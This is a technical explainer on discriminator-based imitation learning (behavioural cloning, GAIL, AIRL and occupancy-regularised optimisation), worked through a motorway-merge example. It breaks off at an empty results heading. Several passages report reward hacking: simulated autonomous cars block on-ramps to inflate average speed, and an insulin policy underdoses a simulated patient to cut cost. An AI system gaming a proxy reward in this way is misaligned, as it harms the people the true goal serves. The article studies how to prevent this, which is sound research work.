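# Discriminator-based imitation: keeping an agent near demonstrated behaviour, and where adversarial training fails

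## Policies, demonstrations and the problem of drift

Discriminator-based imitation is a family of machine-learning methods that make an artificial agent behave like a chosen set of examples. A designer trains two neural networks, a policy that chooses the agent's actions and a discriminator that classifies behaviour as coming from the agent or from the examples. The discriminator's output becomes a reward for the agent, and the reward is higher when the agent's behaviour is harder to distinguish from the examples. Researchers have applied the idea to simulated bodies, robots, music and language models, sometimes as the agent's only reward and sometimes alongside a separate reward for completing a task. The aim in both cases is to keep the agent close to behaviour that people already accept. Agents drift away from such behaviour for two different reasons.

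### A car joining a motorway

When an agent drives a car from a slip road onto a motorway, the *state* is everything that bears on its next decision: the car's speed, the length of slip road left, and the positions and speeds of the vehicles in the nearest lane. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as turning the wheel or pressing the accelerator. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses actions. It gives each possible action a probability in each state, so if a gap is opening ahead, the agent might accelerate with probability 0.9 and brake with probability 0.1. Running the policy from the start of the slip road until the car has merged produces a *trajectory*, the full sequence of states and actions.

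A *reward* is a number for each state and action, such as a small penalty for every second of delay and a very large one for a collision. In *reinforcement learning*, an algorithm runs the policy many times, adds up the reward, and adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. The sum usually discounts future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a little below 1.

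Writing down a good reward for driving is hard. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) lists arrival time, passenger comfort and compliance with traffic law among the factors it would have to weigh, many of which are difficult to measure. Recording a person driving is much easier, which motivates imitation learning. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy from data on the behaviour of one or more proficient agents, collectively "the expert", and notes that the method does not in general aim to outdo the expert.

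### Behavioural cloning and compounding error

The simplest form of imitation is *behavioural cloning*. The designer records which action the driver took in each state and trains a network to predict the action from the state, as one would train a network to label photographs. This requires no reward, trial and error, or simulator.

Unlike a wrong label on a photograph, a wrong turn of the wheel changes the next state the network has to handle. The car ends up slightly too far left, in a position the careful driver never occupied, so the network has no example of what to do there and its next prediction is likely to be worse. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the standard bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a policy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps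 of its own driving. This is because each step carries a chance ε of a first mistake, which in the worst case leads to mistakes at all the remaining steps. For a ten-second merge with ten decisions a second and an error rate of one in a thousand, the policy would average 0.1 mistakes per merge if mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes, and 10 in the worst case.

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues recorded a person steering a kart in a racing game, on a floating track that the kart could fall off, and trained a simple controller on the recordings. Adding recordings did not reduce its falls per lap, because most of the laps were alike and the controller could not learn from any of them how to recover from a mistake. They saw the same problem in a Super Mario game. The expert, a planning program, always jumped obstacles from some distance away, so the cloned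 controller had no example of being right up against an obstacle and often got stuck there.

Their remedy, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), runs the learned policy, has the expert give the right action for every state the policy reached, adds these answers to the data and retrains. After fifteen rounds the kart never fell. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method against compounding error, but DAgger requires an expert who will correct the policy's mistakes one by one.

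How serious the problem is without such help is still an open question in theory. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the quadratic growth is partly a product of how earlier work analysed cloning. They consider an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, and a single network that is used at every time step and can represent the expert's rule. With the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the expert's action, cloning then falls short of the expert by an amount that grows only linearly with the length of the task. If the total reward stays within a fixed range, the shortfall need not grow with length at all. For experts who vary their actions, the quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

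Drift can be worse when actions are continuous. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct control problems in which small disturbances die away by themselves. They prove that a smooth, deterministic imitator still makes a larger error than it does on the expert's own states, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. In their simulation, every learned policy did worse than applying no control. Policies that commit to several actions at a time, or that choose among actions in a more complicated random way, can avoid this problem, and so can plain cloning if the demonstrations are spread widely enough. The result is also a worst case. Foster and colleagues cloned a simulated walker with continuous actions and found that error did not grow with task length.

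The theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues covers every algorithm that learns *solely* from the expert's data. The most important exception here is an algorithm that can also run its policy in the environment and observe where it leads. Falling outside the theorem does not prove that such an algorithm will succeed, but it does explain why the extra trials might be worthwhile.

### A good policy that gets worse

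The second kind of drift can occur without any copying error, for example when a designer takes a policy that already drives acceptably and trains it further on a reward that only approximates what people want.

Laidlaw and colleagues studied a case of this kind in a traffic simulator, where a few autonomous cars share the road with many human drivers. The designer wants a short total commute, but they optimised average speed, a sensible proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary driving. After reinforcement learning, the autonomous cars kept the average high by blocking the on-ramps, so the motorway behind them flowed freely while drivers stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely. When scored by negative commute time, where higher is better, the human-like baseline policy got about −2,280 and the optimised policy about −57,380.

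This is usually called *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the reward given while doing badly by the goal it stood for. The imperfect reward is a *proxy*, and the policy before further optimisation is the *base policy*. In Laidlaw and colleagues' formal definition, a reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true goal over the states and actions that the base policy produces, and hacking has occurred when the optimised policy serves the true goal worse than the base policy did. The second condition is fairly lenient, since a policy that improves only slightly where it could have improved a lot is not hacking. The definition still helps locate the failure in states that the base policy rarely reaches. Human drivers hardly ever stop for good on an on-ramp, so speed and commute time were correlated over the states their driving produced, but optimisation took the policy to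 states where that correlation broke down.

### Measuring where an agent goes

Both kinds of drift concern the states an agent reaches, and two policies can make almost the same decisions and still reach very different ones. The *occupancy measure* records this. It gives, for each state and action, how often a policy visits that state and takes that action there, with later steps discounted:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σ γ^t · 1(s_t = s and a_t = a) ]

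E is the average over trajectories, the sum runs over time steps t = 0, 1, 2, …, and the last factor is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The factor (1 − γ) makes the entries add up to 1.

The slip road can be reduced to two states, *moving* and *stopped*. A moving car either keeps going or brakes to a halt, and a stopped car never finds a gap to move into. Every trajectory starts in the moving state, and γ is 0.99. At each step in that state, policy A brakes to a halt with probability 0.001 and policy B with probability 0.02. The policies are identical in the stopped state. If p is the probability of halting, the share of discounted time that a policy spends moving is (1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − p)), which is 0.91 for A and 0.34 for B. The probabilities of braking differ by only about two percentage points, but because that difference applies at every moving step and a stopped car never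 restarts, policy B spends 66 per cent of its discounted time blocking the ramp, compared with 9 per cent for policy A.

The occupancy measure is a natural target for imitation for two reasons. First, a policy's expected reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of the occupancy times the reward, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected reward under any reward function of state and action, even one nobody has written down. Second, each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, a result from earlier work that Ho and Ermon (2016) restate in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*.

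### The KL penalty, and what a discriminator needs instead

The usual remedy for drift during further optimisation is a *KL penalty*, named for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In each state the agent visits, the penalty compares the action probabilities of the policy in training with those of a fixed reference policy. The divergence is multiplied by a coefficient that the designer sets, and the result is subtracted from the reward. With A as the reference, policy B's divergence is 0.98 · ln(0.98/0.999) + 0.02 · ln(0.02/0.001), or about 0.041, for each step in the moving state. Once B has stopped, the divergence is zero, even though A is seldom in the stopped state. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar four-state problem to prove that penalties on action probabilities cannot in general rule out reward hacking.

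Companies that train language models on human preferences routinely apply a KL penalty. They can compute it easily because a language model assigns an explicit probability to every piece of text it might produce, and the developer has both the model in training and the earlier copy that serves as the reference. A recording of the driver on the slip road provides no such probabilities. It shows that she accelerated, but not how likely she was to do so.

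A discriminator requires samples of behaviour from the reference and the agent, not those probabilities. The designer trains it to output D, the probability that a given sample came from the reference. If the samples are states and actions gathered by running the agent, the comparison also covers where the agent goes, so it can detect the stopped car that the KL penalty misses.

Since samples are enough, the reference can be any of three things, and the choice affects what closeness to it is worth.

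*Demonstrations* are recordings of someone doing the task, such as a hundred merges by a careful driver. They show both the goal and the manner of reaching it, but they are finite. Ho and Ermon point out that in a large environment most combinations of state and action will not appear in the recordings, and that an agent that matched the recordings exactly could never enter those combinations. The recordings need not include the actions. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) compares only transitions from one state to the next, so a log of the car's positions would be enough, without a record of pedals or steering.

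A *dataset* is broader material that nobody collected to demonstrate this task, such as months of traffic logs full of lane changes and jams. It shows what driving looks like, but a separate task reward has to specify where this particular car should go.

A *base policy* is a program, so the designer can run it in the same environment and draw unlimited fresh samples. Its action probabilities are usually available too, so a discriminator is optional here. Staying close to a base policy preserves its faults as well as its strengths. In the traffic simulator, a policy trained directly on commute time scored about −930, compared with −2,280 for the base policy, and an agent held exactly to the base policy would give up that whole difference.

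Training against a discriminator began in image generation. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained one network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability that an image came from the training data, and another, the generator, to turn random noise into images that the discriminator would mistake for training data. The generator did not have to calculate how probable any image was. Two years later, Ho and Ermon applied this method to behaviour in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), where the discriminator learns to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the expert's, and the agent learns to fool it. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60 per cent of the expert's performance. On a simpler task called Reacher, however, cloning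 needed fewer demonstrations. Although GAIL generally needed fewer demonstrations than cloning, it required about as many trials in the simulator as reinforcement learning had needed to train the expert.

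## How the discriminator's error becomes a reward

GAIL trains its two networks in alternation. For the car on the slip road, the designer starts with the careful driver's recordings, an untrained policy and an untrained discriminator, and then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record the states and actions that result. These recordings are the policy's *rollouts*.
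2. Adjust the discriminator so that its output D rises on the driver's state-action pairs and falls on the policy's.
3. Convert the discriminator's output for each pair in the rollouts into a reward.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning on those rewards, then go back to step 1 with the new policy.

Ho and Ermon express the procedure as a contest over a single quantity, which the discriminator's updates increase and the policy's updates decrease:

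E_ref[ log D(s, a) ] + E_agent[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ] − λH(π)

The first term is the average log-probability that the discriminator gives to the correct label on reference pairs, and the second is the same average on the agent's pairs. H is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its actions are, and λ is the weight on H. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on every task except Reacher.

Step 4 credits an action with the rewards that follow it as well as its own, which behavioural cloning does not do. If braking on the slip road looks ordinary in itself but leads to a long stop that the driver never made, the low rewards during the stop count against the decision to brake.

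Ho and Ermon update the policy with *trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO), which limits the KL divergence between the policy before and after each step because the estimates used to compute the step are noisy. This limits how much the policy changes in one round, but over many rounds only the discriminator's reward keeps the policy close to the reference.

### Why the policy needs a reward

An image generator can learn from a discriminator more directly. Each pixel is a smooth function of the generator's weights, so the training algorithm can use the chain rule to calculate how a small change in any weight would change D, then move every weight in the direction that raises D.

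*Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Baram, Anschel and Mannor, 2016) identifies two places where this chain breaks when the output is behaviour. First, the policy outputs probabilities and a random draw picks the action, so the error signal stops at the draw. Second, the environment produces the next state, and a road or an ordinary simulator provides no derivative of that state with respect to the action. *ADAIL* (2020) also describes differentiating through the environment step as often intractable.

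Reinforcement learning avoids both breaks because it needs only the value of the reward. It raises the log-probability of each sampled action in proportion to the total reward that followed. The resulting gradient estimate is correct on average but varies a lot between batches, so training takes many rollouts. The algorithm also ignores the derivative of D with respect to the action, which would show whether slightly harder acceleration would have looked more like the driver's behaviour.

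Baram and colleagues recover that information by rewriting the random action as a mean plus scaled noise and training a second network, a *forward model*, to predict the next state. Gradients can then pass through both the sampled action and the forward model. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, their method scored 3,669 with four demonstrations, against 3,614 for GAIL. Ho and Ermon's expert scored about 3,571, so both methods had reached the expert's level and the comparison is weak evidence of which imitates better. The forward model also has to keep learning, because its training data changes with the policy.

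### What an ideal discriminator computes

For a particular state and action, let p be the reference's occupancy and q the agent's. If the designer draws equally many samples from each, that pair contributes the following to the discriminator's objective:

p · log D + q · log(1 − D)

The derivative with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero when

D = p / (p + q)

This is the ideal discriminator. Dividing D by 1 − D leaves p/q, the *density ratio*, and taking the logarithm gives the *logit*:

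log D − log(1 − D) = log(p/q)

A classifier trained only to label samples therefore estimates how much more often the reference produces a piece of behaviour than the agent does, without anyone computing p or q. This result assumes a network flexible enough to represent the ratio and enough data to learn it. It also assumes equal numbers of agent and reference samples. With twice as many agent samples, every logit would be lower by log 2, or 0.69. *DexDICE* (2026), a method for learning from two sets of expert data without new trials, trains one discriminator for each set and converts each output into a density ratio by the same division.

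Baram and colleagues split the ratio into two factors, one for how likely the state is under each policy and one for how likely the action is in that state. The logs of these factors add up to the logit. In the previous section's two-state slip road, with policy A as the reference and policy B as the agent, the action term for braking is log(0.001/0.02), or −3.0. The state term is +1.0, because A spends more of its time moving than B does, so the logit is −2.0. Once the car has stopped, the action term is zero, as is the KL penalty, but the state term is log(0.09/0.66), so the logit is again −2.0.

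### What the contest measures

Putting the ideal D back into the first two terms of the objective gives the best score any discriminator could reach against the current policy. With m as the even mixture (p + q)/2, that score is

KL(p ‖ m) + KL(q ‖ m) − log 4

The two KL terms together are the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* as Ho and Ermon define it (many authors halve the sum). It is zero when the occupancy measures are identical and reaches log 4, about 1.39, when they have no behaviour in common. A policy that lowers the discriminator's best achievable score therefore reduces this divergence from the reference. When the two match, p equals q for every pair, D is 0.5 everywhere and the score is −log 4, the same as for guessing. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still summarises GAIL as minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence between occupancy measures with an entropy bonus.

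Earlier methods that Ho and Ermon compared against restrict the cost function to weighted sums of designer-chosen features. If those features omit something the expert cares about, an agent can match the expert on all of them and still behave differently. An unrestricted discriminator could in principle detect that difference, but a real network trained on a few recordings is limited and imperfect.

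### A worked example with three behaviours

Suppose a car can join the motorway in three ways. The careful driver accelerates into a gap in 30 per cent of merges, brakes and waits in 10 per cent, and holds a steady speed in 60 per cent. The agent accelerates in 10 per cent, brakes in 30 per cent and holds speed in 60 per cent. If we treat each merge as a single decision, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 for accelerating, 0.25 for braking and 0.5 for holding speed. The corresponding logits are 1.10, −1.10 and 0. The discriminator's best score is −1.28, compared with −1.39 for a perfect match. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is half the difference, or about 0.05.

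With the logit as the reward, reinforcement learning makes accelerating more frequent and braking less frequent. The size of the change depends on the update. If the update multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of half its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1, the agent's new frequencies are 0.18, 0.18 and 0.63.

The old rewards described how the first policy differed from the driver, so they are now wrong. Accelerating is still too rare, but by less, and its logit falls from 1.10 to 0.49. The logit for braking rises from −1.10 to −0.60. Holding speed had a reward of zero, but its share rose when the frequencies were rescaled, so its logit is now −0.06. If the designer recomputes the rewards after every update, all three frequencies are within 0.001 of the driver's after ten updates. With the original rewards, the agent instead accelerates in 98 per cent of merges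 after ten updates, because the reward for accelerating stays at 1.10 even after the agent has passed the driver's 30 per cent.

The example assumes an ideal discriminator at every round. GAIL takes only one gradient step on the discriminator before each policy update, so its rewards lag behind changes in the policy, and training may not converge.

### Three common rewards

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) separates estimating the density ratio from choosing the formula that turns it into a reward. Researchers mostly use one of three formulas, which *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) names by the sign of the rewards they produce.

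| Reward | Accelerate (D = 0.75) | Brake (D = 0.25) | Hold speed (D = 0.5) | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log D | −0.29 | −1.39 | −0.69 | always negative |
| −log(1 − D) | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.69 | always positive |
| log D − log(1 − D), the logit | 1.10 | −1.10 | 0 | either ("neutral") |

All three rewards rank the behaviours in the same order, and the logit is the sum of the other two. If every merge were a single decision, adding a constant to all the rewards would change nothing, so their signs would not matter. Their signs matter when an agent's actions affect how long an episode lasts, because the agent can collect more positive rewards by prolonging the episode or avoid negative ones by ending it.

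The formulas also correspond to different measures of distance. Differentiating GAIL's Jensen–Shannon objective with respect to the agent's frequencies gives the reward −log(1 − D). *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) shows, by substituting the ideal discriminator, that the logit corresponds to *reverse KL*, the divergence of the agent from the reference averaged over the agent's own behaviour. Chirra and colleagues list log D under a divergence that has no name.

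Some formulas in use change the ranking. FAIRL, a variant that Chirra and colleagues associate with *forward KL* (the divergence of the reference from the agent), multiplies the logit by the density ratio and reverses the sign. In the motorway example it would give −3.30 for accelerating, which the agent does too rarely, and +0.37 for braking, which the agent does too often. The argument for FAIRL is that an agent rewarded for slightly exceeding the expert's frequencies will spread out and close in on the expert's behaviour from outside.

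Chirra and colleagues searched for reward formulas empirically. They had a language model propose formulas as code, trained a policy with each, and kept the formulas whose policies ended up closest to the expert. The best formula outperformed the standard ones overall on tasks outside the search, but a formula found this way is not guaranteed to minimise any particular divergence.

### Which class D refers to

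In this account D is always the probability of "reference", but papers differ, and mixing their conventions can reverse the reward. Ho and Ermon use D for the probability that a pair came from the *agent*. Their policy minimises log D, which in the convention here means maximising the reward −log(1 − D). A programmer who copied their objective but trained the discriminator with the opposite labels would maximise −log D instead. In the motorway example, that gives a reward of 1.39 for braking and 0.29 for accelerating, which pushes the agent away from the driver's behaviour.

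Even a single paper can mix conventions. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018), a high D indicates the agent in the printed objective but the expert in the later discussion of rewards. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), the policy maximises log(1 − D) − log D in the background section, but the algorithm uses the same expression with the opposite sign. The names also vary. *Braxlines* (2021) labels log D the "GAIL" reward, whereas Chirra and colleagues give that label to −log(1 − D). A reader can check the convention by calculating the reward for a sample that the discriminator confidently assigns to the reference. For the three formulas in the table, it should be higher than the reward for a sample confidently assigned to the agent.

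### The first GAIL experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL in 2016 on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. They trained an expert for each task with TRPO on the true cost function, then trained the imitators without access to that function. Each demonstration supplied about 50 state-action pairs.

With four demonstrations, GAIL scored 3,614 on Hopper and behavioural cloning scored 51. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, GAIL scored 4,516, cloning scored −494 and the expert scored 4,463. On Ant, a four-legged walker, GAIL reached about three quarters of the expert's score with the same amount of data, while the two older methods, which use hand-chosen features, did worse than random actions. Those methods did much better on the three classic tasks and nearly always matched the expert on pole balancing.

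Cloning did poorly partly because of the test design. To replicate the set-up, Kostrikov and colleagues kept only every twentieth time step of each demonstration. They explain that this thinning makes imitation harder, and that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it has the full trajectories. The results therefore support GAIL when demonstrations are sparse, but do not show that it beats cloning in general.

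Training required a lot of simulated experience. Most of the harder tasks took 500 rounds of 50,000 state-action pairs, or 25 million, and the humanoid took 75 million. Kostrikov and colleagues cut the number of trials by an average factor of ten by reusing old rollouts to train both networks. The discriminator then compares the expert with a mixture of all the agent's past policies, which is not strictly the right comparison. They left out the correction for this because it can make the updates noisy, and report that the method worked well without it. Many variants had appeared by the time *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) compared their design choices by training more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks. The paper noted that a lack of proper comparisons had slowed research.

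### When the discriminator can serve as a lasting reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from demonstrations and infers the reward the expert was pursuing. A designer could then use that reward to train a new agent, perhaps in a different environment. GAIL grew out of this work. Ho and Ermon proved that inferring a reward, with no restrictions on what it can be, and then running reinforcement learning on it produces a policy with the expert's occupancy measure. A designer who wants only the policy can therefore match the occupancy measure directly, without first inferring the reward.

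The drawback is that the final discriminator can't usefully train a new agent. When the original agent matches the expert perfectly, D is 0.5 for every state and action, as Fu and colleagues point out, so a new agent would have no reason to prefer one action to another. Before that point, D does favour some actions over others, but its values reflect the difference between the expert and one particular policy, like the logits that sent the car to 98 per cent acceleration.

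Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, found a way to keep the information. The designer can usually calculate how probable the agent's own behaviour is, even when the expert's probabilities are unknown. Finn and colleagues put the agent's known density q into the discriminator and leave only the reference density to learn:

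D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + q)

The logit is now f − log q. It equals log p − log q only if the learned function f equals log p, which does not depend on the agent. In the motorway example, f would be −1.20 for accelerating, −2.30 for braking and −0.51 for holding speed. When the agent matches the driver, D is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL, but f still has those three values.

Reading f as a reward also requires the assumption, made in *maximum-entropy* inverse reinforcement learning, that the probability of an expert's trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The expert then usually does well and rarely makes choices that lose much reward. Under that assumption, log p is the reward plus a constant. Finn and colleagues prove that training this discriminator follows the same gradient as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and that the policy maximises f plus its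 own entropy. The entropy matters for imitation because an agent that maximised f alone would hold its speed at every merge, the choice with the highest of the three values (−0.51).

Their paper is theoretical and treats each whole trajectory as a single sample. When Fu and colleagues implemented the method, it failed on every benchmark except a simple pendulum. The discriminator overfitted easily when it classified whole trajectories, and it gave the policy a poor signal.

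*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL) works on individual steps. It replaces q with the policy's action probability π(a|s) and uses the logit as the reward. With an unrestricted f, this recovers the expert's log π(a|s), which measures how good each action is compared with the alternatives in the same state. That is a valid reward in the original environment, but it does little more than encourage the agent to copy the expert's action in each state. If a wall moves so that the expert's usual turn leads to a dead end, the reward still favours that turn.

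The underlying difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where s′ is the next state, leaves the best policy unchanged. The added terms cancel from one step to the next, and only a quantity fixed by the starting state remains. An unrestricted reward can absorb these terms into its preferences over actions, and they stop cancelling when the same action leads somewhere new. AIRL gives them a place of their own:

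f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward to keep and h accounts for the rest. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and its states are sufficiently connected. They also prove that a reward must depend only on the state to stay correct under every possible change to the environment's dynamics. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts from the same result.

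Fu and colleagues learned a reward in one environment and used it to train a new policy in another. When they moved the wall of a small maze, only AIRL with a state-only reward produced agents that reached the goal consistently. When they shrank and disabled two legs of a simulated ant, a policy trained on AIRL's reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for the original GAIL policy. The comparison with GAIL is uneven because its policy was not retrained on the damaged body. GAIL leaves no reward to retrain on, which is the limitation the test was meant to show.

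When the environment stayed the same, AIRL with an unrestricted reward and GAIL performed about equally. Making AIRL's reward depend only on the state lowered performance in this setting, with the HalfCheetah score falling from 1,840 to 892. A designer who only wants imitation therefore has little reason to restrict the reward this way.

*f-IRL* (2020) objects to treating f as a reward before training ends. If the discriminator converges fully at each round, its logit must equal the true log density ratio, so f has to include how often the *current* agent visits each state. For the stopped car on the slip road, an unrestricted f would be −2.0 while the agent still blocks the ramp as policy B does, and would rise to 0 once the agent drives like policy A. A designer who saved f halfway through training would get a penalty for stopping that is absent from the final f, though the driver's preferences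 had not changed.

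## Holding a policy near its starting behaviour while it pursues another reward

In GAIL and its descendants, the discriminator supplies the agent's whole reward, so the agent can at best match the reference. A designer who already has an acceptable policy usually wants a better one and trains it further on a task reward, which risks producing unwanted behaviour, such as cars that block the on-ramps. Laidlaw and colleagues propose *occupancy-regularised policy optimisation* (ORPO) for this situation. ORPO subtracts from the task reward a penalty for moving away from the base policy's occupancy measure, which it estimates with a discriminator. The form of the penalty comes from a theorem that limits how badly the policy can do on the true goal.

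### Correlation under the base policy

The theorem puts a number on the correlation that makes a reward a proxy. Let R be the true reward, which the designer has in mind but cannot write down, and R̃ the proxy. Take every state and action the base policy visits, weighted by its occupancy measure, and rescale both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If Z is the rescaled true reward and Z̃ the rescaled proxy, then R̃ is an *r-correlated proxy* when

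E_base[ Z̃(s, a) · Z(s, a) ] = r, with r > 0

Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this definition with an earlier one, under which only a rescaled copy of the true reward was safe to optimise. Hardly any real proxy meets that condition. Their definition also covers rewards that a network learns from human ratings. If the network's mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most 10 per cent of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 0.9.

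### A lower bound on the true reward

The theorem measures drift by the *chi-squared divergence* (χ²) between the two occupancy measures:

χ² = E_agent[ μ_agent(s, a) / μ_base(s, a) ] − 1

The χ² divergence is zero when the measures match and large when the agent often does things the base policy rarely does. On the two-state slip road, with policy A as the base and policy B as the agent, the ratio is 7.4 in the stopped state and 0.37 in the moving state. Averaging the ratio over B's time and subtracting 1 gives a χ² of 4.0.

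For any agent that stays within the states and actions the base policy visits, the theorem states that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

Each gain is an improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy.

The proof splits the rescaled proxy into rZ, which follows the true reward, and a remainder with mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the base policy to another can raise the remainder's mean by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). In the worst case, that much of the proxy gain comes from the remainder and not from the true reward. The rest is r times the true gain, so dividing by r gives the bound.

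Suppose the correlation r is 0.8. Then 1 − r² is 0.36, and the amount to deduct from the proxy gain is 0.6 times the square root of χ². An agent that gains 0.9 on the proxy at a χ² of 1 has a guaranteed true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.375. For an agent that gains 1.1 at a χ² of 4, the lower bound is (1.1 − 1.2)/0.8, or −0.125, so it may still have improved on the base policy, but the theorem doesn't rule out a small loss.

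The same inequality, applied to the proxy itself, shows that the proxy gain can never exceed the square root of χ², so the theorem guarantees a true gain only within a narrow range of proxy gains. At a correlation of 0.8, that range is between 0.6 and 1 times the square root of χ², and the largest true gain guaranteed at a χ² of 1 is 0.5. At a correlation of 0.5, the range shrinks to between 0.87 and 1 times the square root of χ², and the largest guaranteed gain at a χ² of 1 falls to 0.27.

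Dropping the constants from the bound leaves an objective for training:

maximise: proxy reward − λ · √χ², with λ = σ · √(1 − r²)

Here σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. The base policy has no proxy gain and incurs no penalty, so a policy that maximises this objective has a bound of at least zero. Its true reward therefore can't be lower than the base policy's, which rules out reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, but it may not be higher either. They prove that for every correlation between 0 and 1 there is some problem in which a policy beats the base policy on both rewards while visiting only states the base policy visits, but the bound never rises above zero. For every such correlation there are also problems in which maximising the bound yields the best possible policy.

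The method rules out any action that the base policy never takes in a given state, because μ_base is zero there and χ² is infinite. If the only faster way to merge is a manoeuvre that the base policy never makes, the agent can't use it, however safe it is. The right λ also depends on r, which nobody can compute without the true reward.

### Estimating the penalty

In a realistic environment nobody can write down either occupancy measure, so ORPO estimates their ratio. In each round it runs the agent and the base policy for the same number of trajectories and trains a discriminator d to minimise

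E_agent[ log(1 + e^(−d)) ] + E_base[ log(1 + e^d) ]

This is GAIL's discriminator objective with the sign of the logit reversed, so the ideal d is log(μ_agent/μ_base), agent over base. A high d marks behaviour typical of the agent, and ORPO therefore subtracts it:

R′(s, a) = R̃(s, a) − (λ / √χ²) · e^(d(s, a))

The χ² in this formula is an estimate, the average of e^d − 1 over the agent's latest rollouts. The formula includes e^d, the occupancy ratio, because making a state and action more frequent raises χ² in proportion to that ratio. The division by √χ² comes from the square root in the objective. The agent then trains on R′ with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a successor to TRPO that also limits the size of each update, and the next round begins.

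To use a KL penalty on occupancy instead, the designer replaces the last term with λ · d, which adds λ times the previous section's logit reward to the task reward.

The χ² penalty grows much faster than the KL penalty as the agent does something more often than the base policy. Suppose the agent brakes three times as often as the base policy and drives on the hard shoulder 300 times as often. The KL penalty is 1.1 for braking and 5.7 for driving on the hard shoulder, about five times as much. The χ² penalty is proportional to 3 and 300, a hundred times as much. The argument for χ² is that reward hacking usually consists of behaviour the base policy hardly ever shows.

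The steep penalty also makes training fragile, because a small error in d becomes a large one in e^d. Laidlaw and colleagues had to clip the discriminator's contribution to the reward because numerical errors otherwise stopped the training. They also dropped the most extreme 1 per cent of values at each end when estimating χ². Making the clipping limit ten times higher or lower barely changed the results, but any limit that takes effect caps the penalty on the strangest behaviour, so the trained objective is not exactly the one in the theorem. In a blood glucose simulator, the discriminator's output closely matched the exact log ratio for states.

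### Why small changes in action can hide drift

The glucose simulator also provides the clearest case against penalising action probabilities. The agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, while the proxy prioritises the cost of insulin. Training on the proxy with a penalty on action probabilities can produce a policy that is only slightly more likely than the base policy to give a little less insulin. Each dose looks normal, but the shortfalls accumulate, and the patient's glucose typically ends up far outside the healthy range. A discriminator that compares glucose levels would easily detect this, since the base policy seldom lets glucose move that far out of range.

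Policies A and B on the slip road differ in the same way. The KL divergence between their action probabilities, averaged over policy B's discounted time, is 0.014, while the KL divergence between their state occupancies is 0.99.

Measuring the difference in action probabilities another way does not solve the problem. The impossibility proof mentioned earlier covers every penalty in a broad family that includes KL and χ², at any scale. Its example, like the slip road, has a one-way move from a good state to a bad one. The base policy makes that move with probability 1 − γ at each step, and a second policy makes it with twice that probability. As γ approaches 1, the difference in action probabilities shrinks towards zero, but the difference in time spent in the bad state does not. A proxy reward that is higher in the bad state can therefore outweigh the penalty.

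Language models that answer a single prompt are an exception. The model does not influence the prompt, and only one sequence of words leads to any given text, so the KL divergence between action probabilities equals the KL divergence between occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two divergences to differ as developers train models over many turns of conversation or with tools.

### Results in five environments

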